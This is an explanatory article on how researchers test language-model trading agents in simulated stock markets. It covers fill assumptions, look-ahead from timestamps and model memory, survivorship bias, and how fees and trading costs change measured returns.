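# Testing language-model trading agents in simulated stock markets with fees, latency and slippage

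## How a language model trades in a simulated market

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. A trading agent is a program that puts market data into a language model's prompt (the text the model reads before it replies) and turns the reply into orders to buy or sell shares. Ordinary investors are starting to use the same models through their brokers. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, reported that the investment platform Scalable Capital was rolling out a service that lets users place trades with a few prompts.

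Testing a trading agent on a real account is slow and costs money, and nobody can rerun the same weeks. Most researchers therefore use a simulator, which is software that feeds prices to the agent, accepts its orders, works out the price at which each order would have gone through, and keeps the accounts. Working out that price is the hard part, because the order never reached a market.

### From exam questions to trading accounts

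Researchers first tested language models on reading financial text. In *The New Quant*, a survey of language models in investing, Fu (2025) lists the usual tasks: judging the tone of news, extracting facts from company filings and answering numerical questions about accounts. Around 2023, a few groups began to let the model trade. FinMem, an early system, gave the model a layered memory of past events and had it decide on trades. *StockBench* and several live contests followed in 2025. By the end of September 2026, Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, had counted 80 studies in which a system issued trades and the researchers tracked those trades through a backtest, a simulation or a live market.

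One reason for the move was a suspicion that exam marks do not carry over to trading. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) let 13 models trade 20 large US stocks from March to June 2025. GPT-5, then among the strongest models on general tests, gained 0.3%, while buying and holding equal amounts of all 20 stocks gained 0.4%. According to the abstract, most models struggle to beat that passive portfolio, but in the results table eight of the 13 beat it, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Those leads are small given the variation between runs of the same agent on the same days, which for Kimi-K2, the top-ranked model, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

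### One decision, step by step

In rta-bench-1, the US stock benchmark from *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), the agent starts with $100,000 in simulated cash and makes decisions after the close of every fifth trading day. For each decision, the simulator assembles a prompt in three parts. The market part gives the trend of the S&P 500, expected volatility and the number of sectors that are rising. The portfolio part lists the agent's cash and each position with its weight, its gain so far and the number of days held. The stock part covers 56 stocks, with each one's recent returns, distance from the year's high, trading volume and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours.

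The model replies once, with a list of orders in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read. Each order buys a stock until it makes up a given fraction of the account, sells part of a holding, or sets a target weight for a holding. An empty list leaves the portfolio unchanged. The rules allow at most ten stocks and no short selling, so the model cannot bet on a stock's price falling.

The simulator then fills the orders. In rta-bench-1, it fills every order at the next morning's opening price and deducts a trading cost. After a purchase, cash falls by the price of the shares plus the trading cost, holdings rise by the number of shares bought, and the new balances go into the next prompt. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on Chinese stocks, also includes the results of the last round of orders, so the prompt shows any orders that failed.

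Orders sometimes fail because language models produce broken JSON or try to spend money they do not have. Wang's simulator records an unreadable reply and leaves the portfolio unchanged until the next decision. Zhu and colleagues give the model up to three retries and then treat the reply as "no trade". In *StockBench*, the model has to revise its decisions until the account can pay for them. These rules determine whether a model that makes an arithmetic mistake loses a turn or gets to try again, so benchmarks with different rules measure slightly different things.

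Trading systems also differ in how much of the trading the model does. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026), the model only gives each asset a number between −1 and 1, and shared code turns those numbers into a portfolio. STEWARD, the system described in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026), gives the model more of the work, divided among nine roles such as news analyst and portfolio manager. But the model still chooses only a target weight, while ordinary code calculates the order size and skips any purchase whose planned entry price is more than 5% away from the market price.

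Each prompt contains the balances left by earlier fills, so the fill price can change later decisions as well as the final score. Xue ran the same agents on the same price paths under several sets of trading conditions. The first decision was identical under every set, but the portfolios differed after that, so later decisions could differ too.

### What happens to an order on an exchange

A share has no single price at any given moment. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders that it ranks by price and then by arrival time. Here is an invented one for a stock that last traded at $100.00:

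| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell orders | $100.05 | 400 |
| Sell orders | $100.02 | 200 |
| Buy orders | $99.98 | 300 |
| Buy orders | $99.95 | 500 |

The four-cent gap between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest price a seller will accept is the bid-ask spread. Traders usually state it in basis points (bp), or hundredths of one percent, so four cents on $100 is 4 bp.

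Suppose an agent wants to buy 500 shares. A market order buys at the lowest prices available in the order book, which here means 200 shares at $100.02 and 300 at $100.05. The agent pays $50,019, an average of $100.038 per share. With a limit order, the agent sets the highest price it will pay. A limit of $100.02 buys the first 200 shares, and the order for the other 300 stays in the book as the highest-priced buy order. Those shares fill only if somebody later sells at that price, which may never happen.

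Suppose the agent began the day with $100,000 and used the market order, which left it with 500 shares and $49,981 in cash. The stock closes at $100 that day, so the account is worth $99,981. Over the next three days the stock closes at $104, $98 and $102, and the account is worth $101,981, $98,981 and $100,981. Three figures usually summarise a series of daily values like this.

The return is the change in value divided by the starting value, here 0.98%. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak. Here the value fell from $101,981 to $98,981, a drawdown of 2.9%. Two agents with equal returns can have very different drawdowns, which matters to anyone who might have to withdraw money while the value is down.

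The Sharpe ratio sets the average return against its bumpiness. For daily data:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (average daily return above cash ÷ standard deviation of daily returns)

The 252 is the number of trading days in a year. If cash earns nothing, the four daily returns in the example average 0.27% with a standard deviation of 2.34%, which gives a ratio of about 1.8. That would be exceptional for a fund over ten years, but here it comes from four days, two of them good, and the ratio doesn't show how many days it is based on. Xue's runs of 12 decisions produced average ratios as high as 11, and Xue warns against comparing them with anything outside the experiment.

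### The idealised fill

Many simulators have only a file of daily prices and no order book. The easiest way to handle a 500-share order is then to fill all of it at once, free of charge, at the last price in the file. This is the idealised fill, in which trading never changes the value of the account. If the agent wants a fraction *a* of an account worth *V* in a stock priced at *p*, the simulator sets the holding to *aV/p* shares, and the account is still worth *V*. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), a live benchmark, updates its portfolios by this rule.

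An idealised fill leaves out fees, latency and slippage. Fees are what the broker and others charge for the trade. Latency is the time the model takes to compose its reply and the order takes to reach the exchange, during which the price can move. Slippage is the difference between the price when the agent decided and the price it got. In the example, the agent's slippage was the $19 it paid above the last price. Half the spread accounted for $10, and reaching the second row of sell orders added the other $9. Some simulators, such as *StockSim*, include latency and slippage.

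A cost of $19 on a $50,000 order is only 3.8 bp, but it adds up when an agent trades often. An agent that bought or sold half its account every day on those terms would pay about $1,560 over the 82 trading days of *StockBench*, or 1.6% of the starting account. That is more than some agents' lead over the passive portfolio in that benchmark. The order book above is invented, and the largest US stocks usually trade on a narrower spread, so the figure is only an illustration.

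A simulator that ignores trading costs can rank agents incorrectly if some pay more than others. Xue sees little reason to expect equal costs, because strategies trade at different rates. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that in Alpha Arena, a contest by the startup Nof1, one version of Grok placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418 under the same prompt. With idealised fills, neither would incur trading costs. Yet of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only 47 report explicit transaction costs.

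### Four settings for a test

Researchers test trading agents in four settings. They differ in where the prices come from and in what happens to an order.

A replay gives the agent recorded market data in time order, as if the events were happening now. The prices and news are real, but the simulator assumes that the agent's order is filled and that it doesn't change later prices. The main advantage is that tests can be repeated. Wang tested six models on three different market years in 91 runs, which no live test would allow. The disadvantage is that a model's training data may have included information about those years. Xue avoids this by generating price paths from a random formula, so no model can have seen them, but the prices don't belong to any actual company.

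Paper trading uses live prices and simulated money. The model can't have memorized the test period, because it hasn't happened yet. But the simulation still has to assume how each order would be filled, because no other trader sees it. Feng and colleagues ran STEWARD this way for 102 trading days in a broker's paper account. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), several agents with $10,000 each in simulated capital traded US stocks and funds hourly from 19 November 2025. Models released after such a test can't be run live on the same days.

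An artificial market has no outside price. Simulated traders send orders to a simulated exchange, which sets the price by matching them. An order's effect on the price is therefore real within the simulation, but the traders' behaviour is an assumption. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) is an early version with language models as the traders, and its order-matching system follows the rules of actual stock markets. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to 1,000 small investors of three types, who buy what looks cheap, follow trends, or react to the latest chatter. After each round, the exchange updates everyone's cash and shares, and the traders use the new prices to make their next decisions.

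*Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow (2026)* shows how much a simulated market's assumptions can affect its results. In its simulation, 15 agents trade for 25 rounds against large standing orders of 300 shares each at $99.50 and $100. Every last price in the audited runs fell between those two figures. The agents could hardly have moved the price further, whatever they thought the stock was worth, so the paper draws no conclusions about price impact from the small movements. Artificial markets are useful for studying crowds, such as what happens when many traders rely on the same model, but they are a poor way to test whether one agent would make money in New York.

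When models trade with real money, the fees, delays and fills are real, but researchers must still assume that results from a small account over a few weeks hold for larger accounts and other periods. Alpha Arena gave each of eight models $10,000 for each of four two-week contests. ThinkAdvisor put the combined loss at about a third of the capital, with six of the 32 results in profit. Most of the other evidence on real money comes from cryptocurrency. The largest case in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production (2026)* covers 3,505 user-funded accounts that traded small crypto tokens for 21 days.

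Even Alpha Arena is imperfect evidence of how models trade equities. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the contest, reports that the models bought synthetic tokens that track US tech stocks, on a platform whose liquidity and settlement rules differ from those of an ordinary US share account. ThinkAdvisor, however, describes the contests as trading in the stocks themselves. The money and the fills were real, but the trades did not take place on a stock exchange.

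## Replaying past markets without revealing the future

A replay covers days whose outcome the researchers already know, and the files containing the prices and news the agent should see also contain that outcome. The test has look-ahead if the agent uses information that did not yet exist at the simulated moment of decision. Its return is then a poor guide to how it would trade in the future. Look-ahead can enter through the data, the text on which the model trained, or the choice of stocks.

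### The simulated clock

A replay runs on a simulated clock that moves from one decision to the next. Each price, filing, headline and note in the agent's memory carries a timestamp, and the simulator shows the agent only items stamped before the current decision. The timestamp has to record when people could first read the item, which may be long after the event it describes. A company's financial quarter might end on 31 March, for example, while its accounts come out in late April. Agencies also revise government statistics, so a replay of May needs the growth figure as it stood in May, even if the agency corrected it in June.

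Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPM*, apply this rule to every single record in a benchmark on the stocks of the S&P 500. A record can enter a decision at time *T* only if its availability time is *T* or earlier. How they set that time depends on the kind of data:

| Data | When the agent can first see it |
|---|---|
| Prices and trading volume | When the five-minute interval they describe has ended |
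| Company filings | When the US market regulator's filing system accepted them |
| Economic statistics | On the day of release, in the version that existed then |
| News articles | 30 minutes after publication |

News feeds often have incomplete timestamps, so a simulator needs a rule for handling them. In rta-bench-1, Wang settles every doubtful case by showing the headline late, so the agent loses a little news but never gets any early. A headline counts for a day's decision only if it came out before the market closed, at 16:00 New York time or at 13:00 on short trading days. If the feed gives a date without a time, the headline counts from the end of that day. If it gives a time without a time zone, the simulator assumes New York time. If the time was actually in UTC, which is four or five hours ahead, the agent sees the headline some hours late.

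Any notes an agent keeps need the same protection. A lesson it wrote down after a bad trade in June must not appear in a replay of May. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), another benchmark on US stocks, therefore sends all data requests through one filter, TimeGate, which also covers the agent's memory and its archive of old news.

Researchers' own changes can also reveal the future. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a prompt improved using later results cannot be used in an earlier part of the replay as if it had existed then. They reviewed 18 papers on trading systems, and timing mattered in 14 of them. All 14 described some of their timing rules, but none stated both when each kind of input became available and how a decision turned into a fill. Readers therefore can't check the published returns, though this gap in reporting doesn't show that the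 returns are wrong.

### Why an order cannot fill at the closing price that triggered it

A file of daily prices typically has one row per stock per day, listing the opening, high, low and closing prices and the volume. Suppose an agent buys any stock that closes above its average price of the last 50 days. It can check this only after the closing trade is over, so the next price it can normally get is the following morning's open. A simulator that fills the order at the closing price lets the agent trade at a price that was no longer available when it decided to buy. Xu and colleagues accept a fill at the closing price only if the test specifies an order that could really have obtained it.

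In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the mistake matters by changing one rule at a time while keeping everything else the same. They tested six forecasting methods, none of them language-model agents, on large US and Chinese stocks from 2016 to 2024. The methods ranged from a simple momentum rule, which buys recent winners, to a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. In the correct version, each method used data up to the close and bought at the next open, and the Sharpe ratios after costs were between −0.20 and 0.93.

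Filling at the same day's close changed little. For the four more complex methods, the Sharpe ratio rose by an average of 0.07 in the US and 0.06 in China. Filling at the same day's open had a much larger effect, because the method still used that day's high, low, close and volume, none of which exist when the market opens. The Sharpe ratio of a ridge regression, a simple linear forecast, went from 0.68 to more than 22 on the US stocks. In effect, each morning the simulator bought the stocks that went on to rise that day. When the researchers hid the later prices and volumes in a test on 2024 data, the gain collapsed.

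Filling at the same day's close appeared harmless in this study, but all the signals came from prices and volumes, which probably contain little information about what will happen overnight. News can reveal more about overnight price moves, because companies often publish their results in the evening.

### Headlines from after the close

Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date. A headline published at 16:05 is then paired with the 16:00 closing price, so the simulator can let the agent buy at a price set five minutes before the news came out.

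Wang tested the effect of timing with a rule that needs no language model. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells it short for one day after a miss or a cut. On data from 2026, with headlines matched by calendar date and trades running from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 bp per trade over 444 trades. When Wang let the rule use each headline only after its publication time and traded from the next open, it lost 6.7 bp per trade over 458 trades.

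The difference comes mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned an average of 103.0 bp when matched by date and lost an average of 8.3 bp when replayed by publication time. If each headline led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the date-matched version lost about 15 bp each, so all the profit came from news that was not yet public.

Wang found the same pattern across kinds of news. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, sorted headlines from three market years into eleven types and marked each headline as good or bad for the stock. Five of the 22 combinations had a statistically significant link to the next day's return when Wang matched headlines by calendar date, but none did when Wang used publication times and the next open. Earnings news was especially prone to the error because 39% of those headlines appeared after the close, compared with 1% of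 headlines about analysts' ratings. A benchmark that matches by date will therefore overstate an agent's performance most if the agent trades on earnings.

The date matching and the impossible fill distorted returns in combination. In a further experiment, Wang gave two models the evening's headlines too early but still filled their orders at the next open. Over 18 pairs of runs, the early headlines changed the return by an average of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to +1.9, so there was no measurable gain. By the next open, the price already reflected most of the news. The early headlines still made the agents look riskier, increasing their maximum drawdown by 2.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

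### Testing a replay with a random future

Even with careful timestamps, a bug in the simulator can leak later data into the model's prompts. To check for this, Wang picks a cut day, replaces every price and headline after it with random ones, and reruns the replay. The rerun uses the model's recorded replies, so it needs no new calls to the model. Every prompt up to the cut must match the original byte for byte. If a prompt differs, something from after the cut must have reached it.

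This works only if the cut falls on a day when the agent makes a decision. Suppose the agent decides after the close on days 50 and 55, and a bug adds headlines from later that evening to each prompt. If the cut is at the close of day 50, that evening's headlines are random in the new version, so the day 50 prompt changes and the check fails, which exposes the bug. If the cut is on day 52, the headlines from the evening of day 50 are still the real ones, so that prompt stays the same. The day 55 prompt changes, but the check misses the bug because it doesn't compare prompts from after the cut.

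Wang's software had exactly this weakness. It made its cuts at 30%, 55% and 80% of each period, while the agents decided every fifth trading day. To measure the effect, Wang planted four bugs in twelve recorded runs:

- headlines matched by calendar date
- the next day's return added to the prompt
- headline times read four hours early
- one headline in twenty dated three days early

In the 2026 runs, none of the three cuts fell on a decision day, and the check caught only the three-day bug. Across all periods, it caught 36 of the 48 planted bugs. After Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 and raised no false alarms on the original software.

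A replay can pass the check and still reveal the future, because the check relies on the dates in the data. If the news supplier dated a headline three days too early, the check would treat it as part of the past and leave it in place. Qu and Chen built related tests for CLQT, including fake documents that should never show up in an agent's decisions, but did not run them in their published experiments.

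### What the model already knows

Even if the simulator withholds all data from after the simulated time, the language model may have learned about the test period in training. This can happen whenever the replay covers days before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a model whose output listed COVID-19 as a risk when it was given earnings calls from 2019.

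Wang used a recall probe to measure this memory, giving GPT-5.6 Luna the name of a stock and a 20-day window in 2022, but no market data, and asking how the stock had moved. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 means that it ordered the moves perfectly and 0 that its order was unrelated to the real one. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The correlation for 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. A ranking of these models on 2022 data would therefore compare models with very different amounts of memory of that year's stock moves.

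A low score on such a probe is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Xu and colleagues note, a model that fails to answer one question may still hold the information and use it when another prompt elicits it.

Researchers often test whether a trading agent is relying on memory by comparing its results before and after its training cutoff. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the study *Profit Mirage* found that agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. The market also changed between the two periods, so some or all of the drop could have come from harder trading conditions.

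Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found a further problem with this comparison. They tested five leading models on general forecasting questions instead of trades, and scored only questions whose answers came out at least 30 days after the cutoff, so no model could have memorized the answers. Yet four of the five did significantly better on the older half of the questions than on the newer half, a pattern researchers usually read as leakage. The likely cause is that a model knows most about the months around its cutoff, and this knowledge becomes outdated.

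They also proved that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. Let *m* be the model's average error on questions from before the cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*

where *m*₀ is the error it would make with legitimate knowledge alone and *L* is the reduction that comes from memorized outcomes. The test only measures *m*. An error of 0.15 could come from an honest 0.15 with no leakage, or from an honest 0.25 with a leakage of 0.10. Any value of *L* from 0 to 1 − *m* fits the results equally well, however many questions the researchers add.

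Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that without that memory a model would give an event a 60% chance, and the event happened. With the squared error that Zhang and Stadie use, that forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

Researchers need an outside reference to separate memory from skill. They can look for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff, because knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops at once. They can also compare the model with one whose training data end before the test period. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage in current models. In five other cases that the simple comparison would have flagged, they found no significant leakage, though they could have missed a small amount.

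### Keeping memory out of the test

Zhang and Stadie cite evidence that simply telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events fails to suppress recall, so benchmarks use other methods.

Cai and colleagues ran their test from 2 March to 1 May 2026, after the training cutoff of every model in it. If the cutoffs are right, the models can't have memorized the outcomes, but the test covers only 44 trading days in a single market. A model released next year will probably have trained on those months, so the researchers will have to test it on a later period and can't compare it with the older models on equal terms. In the Chinese benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, only one of ten short test periods lies after the cutoff of the model they studied most closely, whereas live tests always take place after the cutoff.

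Models' knowledge cutoffs are uncertain. *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark on options instead of shares, tested eight models on data from 2025. Four of the vendors had published no cutoff, and a fifth gave January 2026, after the test period had ended. Published dates can also be off by months. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites work in which a model's knowledge effectively ended well before the vendor's date. *FinCutBench* (2026) uses dated questions about financial facts to show, month by month, where a model's knowledge ends.

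Another approach is to train a new model only on text from before a given date. DatedGPT, which *FinCutBench* lists as one remedy, does this. It makes old market years usable again, but only for testing that model, so it can't show how Claude or ChatGPT would trade.

Hiding which stock and year a model is looking at makes it harder for the model to use what it remembers. In rta-bench-1's blind runs, stocks become S01, S02 and so on, dates become day numbers, and every price series starts at 100. The software also masks company names, well-known executives and products in the headlines, and rescales price targets to match the new prices.

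Zhu and colleagues also hide names and dates in their benchmark, KTD-FIN. When an agent uses a tool to look up data, the software replaces the alias in the request with the real ticker, fetches the data, and restores the alias before the model sees the result. To test the masking, the researchers asked ten models to identify the stock and date from masked data in 200 cases. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the stock and the date, to within seven trading days, in more than 1.5% of cases.

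When the model that Zhu and colleagues studied in depth saw real stock names, it called one stock a "liquor leader" and justified another purchase with a price jump on 18 October, although the benchmark contains no news or company descriptions. When names and dates were hidden, it wrote about recent returns and volatility instead. Given only a list of stocks and its account balance, it traded if the names were real and stayed in cash if they were hidden.

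The returns changed much less. With research tools, this model's median return was −2.11% with real names and −1.83% without. Wang also found a small difference. In 43 pairs of runs that differed only in the masking, those with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more, mostly because the agents held more stock. GPT-5.6 Luna, which recalled 2022 well, did not forecast better when it could see the names. Memory therefore seems to have helped these agents little, which is hard to reconcile with the large drop in *Profit Mirage*. Different prompts and models may explain the discrepancy, and Wang warns that an agent asked other questions might make more use of what it remembers.

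Masking works best when the data contains few identifying details. KTD-FIN gives its agents only prices, volumes and figures computed from them, so its low recovery rates don't carry over to a benchmark with news. A headline can describe a merger or lawsuit that identifies a company even after the software replaces its name. Some years are also recognizable from their price movements. In 2020, the S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, a fall distinctive enough for a model to recognize without the date. Removing too much also deprives agents of knowledge an analyst could legitimately use, such as what a company does.

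**Filtering the data.** Record-level checks such as OpenPM's availability rule and CLQT's TimeGate control what enters the prompt. They don't affect what the model learned in training, and neither does Wang's test with a random future, which never calls the model. Benchmarks therefore combine a filter with some protection against memory. OpenPM and CLQT add test periods after the training cutoff, while rta-bench-1 adds blind runs and the recall probe. Each OpenPM run also produces a certificate that records whether it passed the leakage checks. All five models in Cai and colleagues' main experiment passed, although Claude Opus 4.7's training cutoff was only about two months before the test. The researchers describe the audit as a way to reduce the risk of leakage, and it does not prove that there is none.

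### Which stocks are in the replay

The list of stocks can reveal the future before the agent makes any decisions. The 56 stocks in rta-bench-1 belong to today's largest US companies. Nobody could have known in January 2020 which companies would survive and stay or become large enough to make the list. Researchers call the resulting error survivorship bias.

Holding all 56 stocks in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In 2022 the same portfolio lost 12.4% and the fund lost 18.6%. In 2026, close to the date of the list, the portfolio gained 11.4% and the fund gained 12.1%. Equal weighting may explain some of the gap, but survivorship bias would produce a lead that disappears as the test approaches the present.

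Almost any purchase from such a list looks like a good choice. Over the 20 trading days after a decision, the stocks that Wang's agents bought beat the index fund by 1.01% on average, but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%, so beating the fund is weak evidence of skill. It is fairer to compare an agent with another portfolio from the same list, and none of the six models matched the equal-weight portfolio on average in 2020.

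To avoid survivorship bias, the simulator must rebuild the list of eligible companies as it stood on each day of the replay, including those that later shrank, went bankrupt or were taken over. Hiding names or filtering headlines doesn't correct this bias. The simulator also needs a rule for what the agent receives when a company it holds leaves the market. OpenPM checks which companies belong to the S&P 500 at every five-minute step. This makes little difference over its two-month period, with 504 eligible companies in an index of about 500, but many more companies join and leave the index over several years.

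Xu and colleagues assessed the choice of stocks in 14 papers, of which 11 gave a reason for the choice or mentioned a limitation. None rebuilt the historical list or explained how its backtest handled companies that dropped out. Some selection rules openly rely on future information. FinCon, a system in which several language-model agents manage a portfolio together, admitted only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. An investor at the start of the test could not have applied that rule, because some of the articles had not yet been published. Nobody has estimated how much this rule added to FinCon's returns.

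Xu and colleagues would allow a short fixed list of stocks if the researchers chose it using only information from before the test period and drew no conclusions about other stocks. A list of today's best-known companies does not meet the first condition in a replay of 2020, because choosing it relies on later information.

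## Charging fees and running costs

Brokers, regulators and governments publish many of their charges, so a trader can calculate part of a trade's cost before sending the order. A simulator can charge these amounts exactly, but must estimate the spread and market impact. Many researchers still leave out the published charges or describe them only in part. Xu and colleagues assessed cost reporting in 14 papers and found that seven disclosed something about costs, but none gave both a commission and a second trading cost for all its experiments.

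### What the simulator charges, and when

| Charge | What it depends on | When it comes out of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Broker commission | Value of the order, number of shares, or a flat sum per order | At each fill |
| Exchange and regulatory fees | Value or number of shares, often for sales only | At each fill |
| Transaction tax | Value, on whichever side the law taxes | At each fill |
| Interest on borrowed money | Size of the loan | Every day, including weekends |
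| Stock-borrowing fee | Current value of the borrowed shares | Every day, including weekends |

Charges on a sale come out of the proceeds. Qu and Chen also deduct them from the profit on each sale, which they measure against the average purchase price. If an agent bought 100 shares at $90 and 100 at $110, its average purchase price is $100, and selling 50 of them at $104 with a $1 fee earns a profit of $199.

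Many simulators charge commission as a percentage of the order's value. Qu and Chen's cost settings range from 0.5 to 2 basis points (bp), but the broker whose paper account they used charged about $1 per fill, whatever the size. That is 0.05 bp of a $200,000 order but 10 bp of a $1,000 order, so a simulator that charges 0.5 bp would greatly understate a small account's costs.

**US regulatory fees.** The SEC (2026), the US market regulator, set its fee at $20.60 per million dollars of sales from 4 April 2026 until 60 days after Congress passes the agency's fiscal 2027 budget. Brokers pass the fee on to customers. National Life's *SEC Activity Assessment Fee Update Effective April 2026* says the fee is deducted from customers' sale proceeds, and gives the rate as zero from 14 May 2025 until the April change. A replay of March to May 2026 therefore needs both rates.

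Brokers also owe FINRA, the body that supervises them, a fee on sales under its *Section 1 — Member Regulatory Fees*. FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* sets the fee at $0.000195 per share in 2026, capped at $9.79 per trade, and $0.000232 per share in 2027. In a Federal Register filing (2026), FINRA proposed a further $0.000001 per share from May to December 2026 to fund the industry's central record of orders.

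Selling 500 shares at $100 would then cost $1.03 for the SEC, 10 cents for FINRA and 0.05 cents for the order record. The total of $1.13 is 0.23 bp of the sale, far less than the 3.8 bp of slippage in the earlier example. Selling $50,000 of a $2 stock means selling 25,000 shares, which raises the fees to $5.93, or 1.2 bp.

**Chinese transaction tax.** China charges stamp duty on sales of A-shares, the shares listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The government halved the duty to 0.05% (5 bp) of the sale value on 28 August 2023, and only the seller pays it. The US has no comparable tax, and the duty is about 22 times the US fees on the $100 stock. Charges from the exchanges, the regulator and the clearing house add roughly 0.6 bp to each purchase or sale.

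**Financing.** An agent that borrows to buy shares pays interest until it repays the loan, even when it isn't trading. If an agent with $100,000 borrows another $50,000 at 6% to hold $150,000 of shares, it pays $3,000 a year in interest, or 3% of its own money. An agent that sells short pays to borrow the shares, at 0.3% to 1% a year in Qu and Chen's settings, and lenders can charge far more for shares that are in short supply. Qu and Chen's simulator adds up these costs daily, using the US central bank's policy rate plus a markup for the broker. The costs were zero in their experiments because the agents could neither borrow nor sell short.

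### From cost per trade to cost per year

Suppose an agent replaces a fraction *u* of its portfolio *n* times a year and pays *c* for every dollar it trades. Each replacement involves selling *u* and buying *u*, so

yearly cost drag = 2 × *u* × *n* × *c*

An agent that replaces its whole portfolio every week, at a fee of 5 basis points (bp) on each purchase and sale, pays 2 × 1 × 52 × 5 = 520 bp a year, or 5.2% of the portfolio's value. Replacing a fifth of the portfolio every two weeks would cost 2 × 0.2 × 26 × 5 = 52 bp, or about 0.5%. A charge that applies only to sales is counted once, so Chinese stamp duty of 5 bp would alone cost the weekly trader 52 × 5 = 260 bp, or 2.6% a year.

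The factor of 2 causes confusion because researchers define turnover differently. Cai and colleagues add purchases and sales together, while Qu and Chen count only one side. Qu and Chen's reference agent had a turnover of 0.15 per round over 26 rounds, so it traded about 2 × 0.15 × 26 = 7.8 times the value of its portfolio. It paid $3,353 in trading costs on a starting account of $1 million, which is about 4.3 bp per dollar traded. A reader who took 0.15 to include both sides would calculate twice that cost per dollar.

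Short positions add to the value traded. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had language models score 100 US stocks each day of 2024. For every dollar of capital, the simulated portfolio held a dollar of the ten highest-scoring stocks and sold short a dollar of the ten lowest. It kept each day's picks for five trading days, so it replaced about a fifth of its positions each day. Closing the old positions and opening new ones meant trading up to 80 cents a day per dollar of capital. At the paper's rate of 10 bp, trading costs reduce returns by up to 8 bp a day, or about 20% a year. The reduction is smaller if some stocks are picked again and the simulator charges only for the net change in holdings.

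### How good a trade has to be

Suppose an agent buys a share at price *P* and sells it after the price has risen by a fraction *g*. It pays *P*(1 + *c*) and receives *P*(1 + *g*)(1 − *c*). It makes money only if

*g* > 2*c* / (1 − *c*)

which is very close to 2*c*. At 5 bp a side, the price has to rise by slightly more than 10 bp before the trade pays for itself. A flat commission raises this threshold for small orders. Paying $1 to buy and $1 to sell adds 20 bp on a $1,000 order and 0.1 bp on a $200,000 order.

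The threshold also determines how often an agent has to be right. If each trade gains or loses the same fraction *m* before costs, and the agent is right with probability *p*, its average gain is (2*p* − 1)*m*. That exceeds 2*c* when

*p* > ½ + *c*/*m*

With costs of 5 bp a side, the agent has to be right more than 55% of the time to profit from moves of 1%, but only a little over 51% of the time if the moves are 4%. Short-term traders usually face smaller moves, so they need more accurate forecasts to cover the same fee.

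An agent that already owns stock A should compare buying stock B with keeping A. Switching means paying for both a sale and a purchase, so it makes sense only if the agent expects B to outperform A by at least about 10 bp over the period.

### Subtracting fees afterwards

The simplest way to account for fees is to run the test without them, work out what the trades would have cost, and subtract the total. A similar calculation shows how a result depends on the cost rate. Cai and colleagues run the agent once with trading costs, then recompute its return with costs at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original level:

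return = (final value + (1 − *m*) × costs paid) / starting value − 1

GPT-4o-mini, trading daily, returned 5.1% after costs of 1.7% of its starting capital. Doubling the costs would reduce the return to 3.4%. This calculation needs no new calls to the model, but it assumes that the agent would have placed the same orders at every cost level.

A fee charged inside the simulation can change the agent's orders. Suppose an agent with $10,000 tries to spend it all on a stock priced at $500, and the simulator allows only whole shares. Without a fee, it buys 20 shares. With a $1 commission, it can afford only 19 and keeps $499 in cash. If the stock then rises 10%, the account is worth $10,949 instead of $11,000, so the $1 fee cost $51. If the stock falls 10%, the account is worth $9,049 instead of $9,000, so the fee saved $49. Subtracting the fee after the simulation would make the final value $1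 lower in both cases.

This is an extreme case. The effect is usually much smaller for a large account or a simulator that allows fractional shares, but the lower balance in the next prompt can still change the model's reply.

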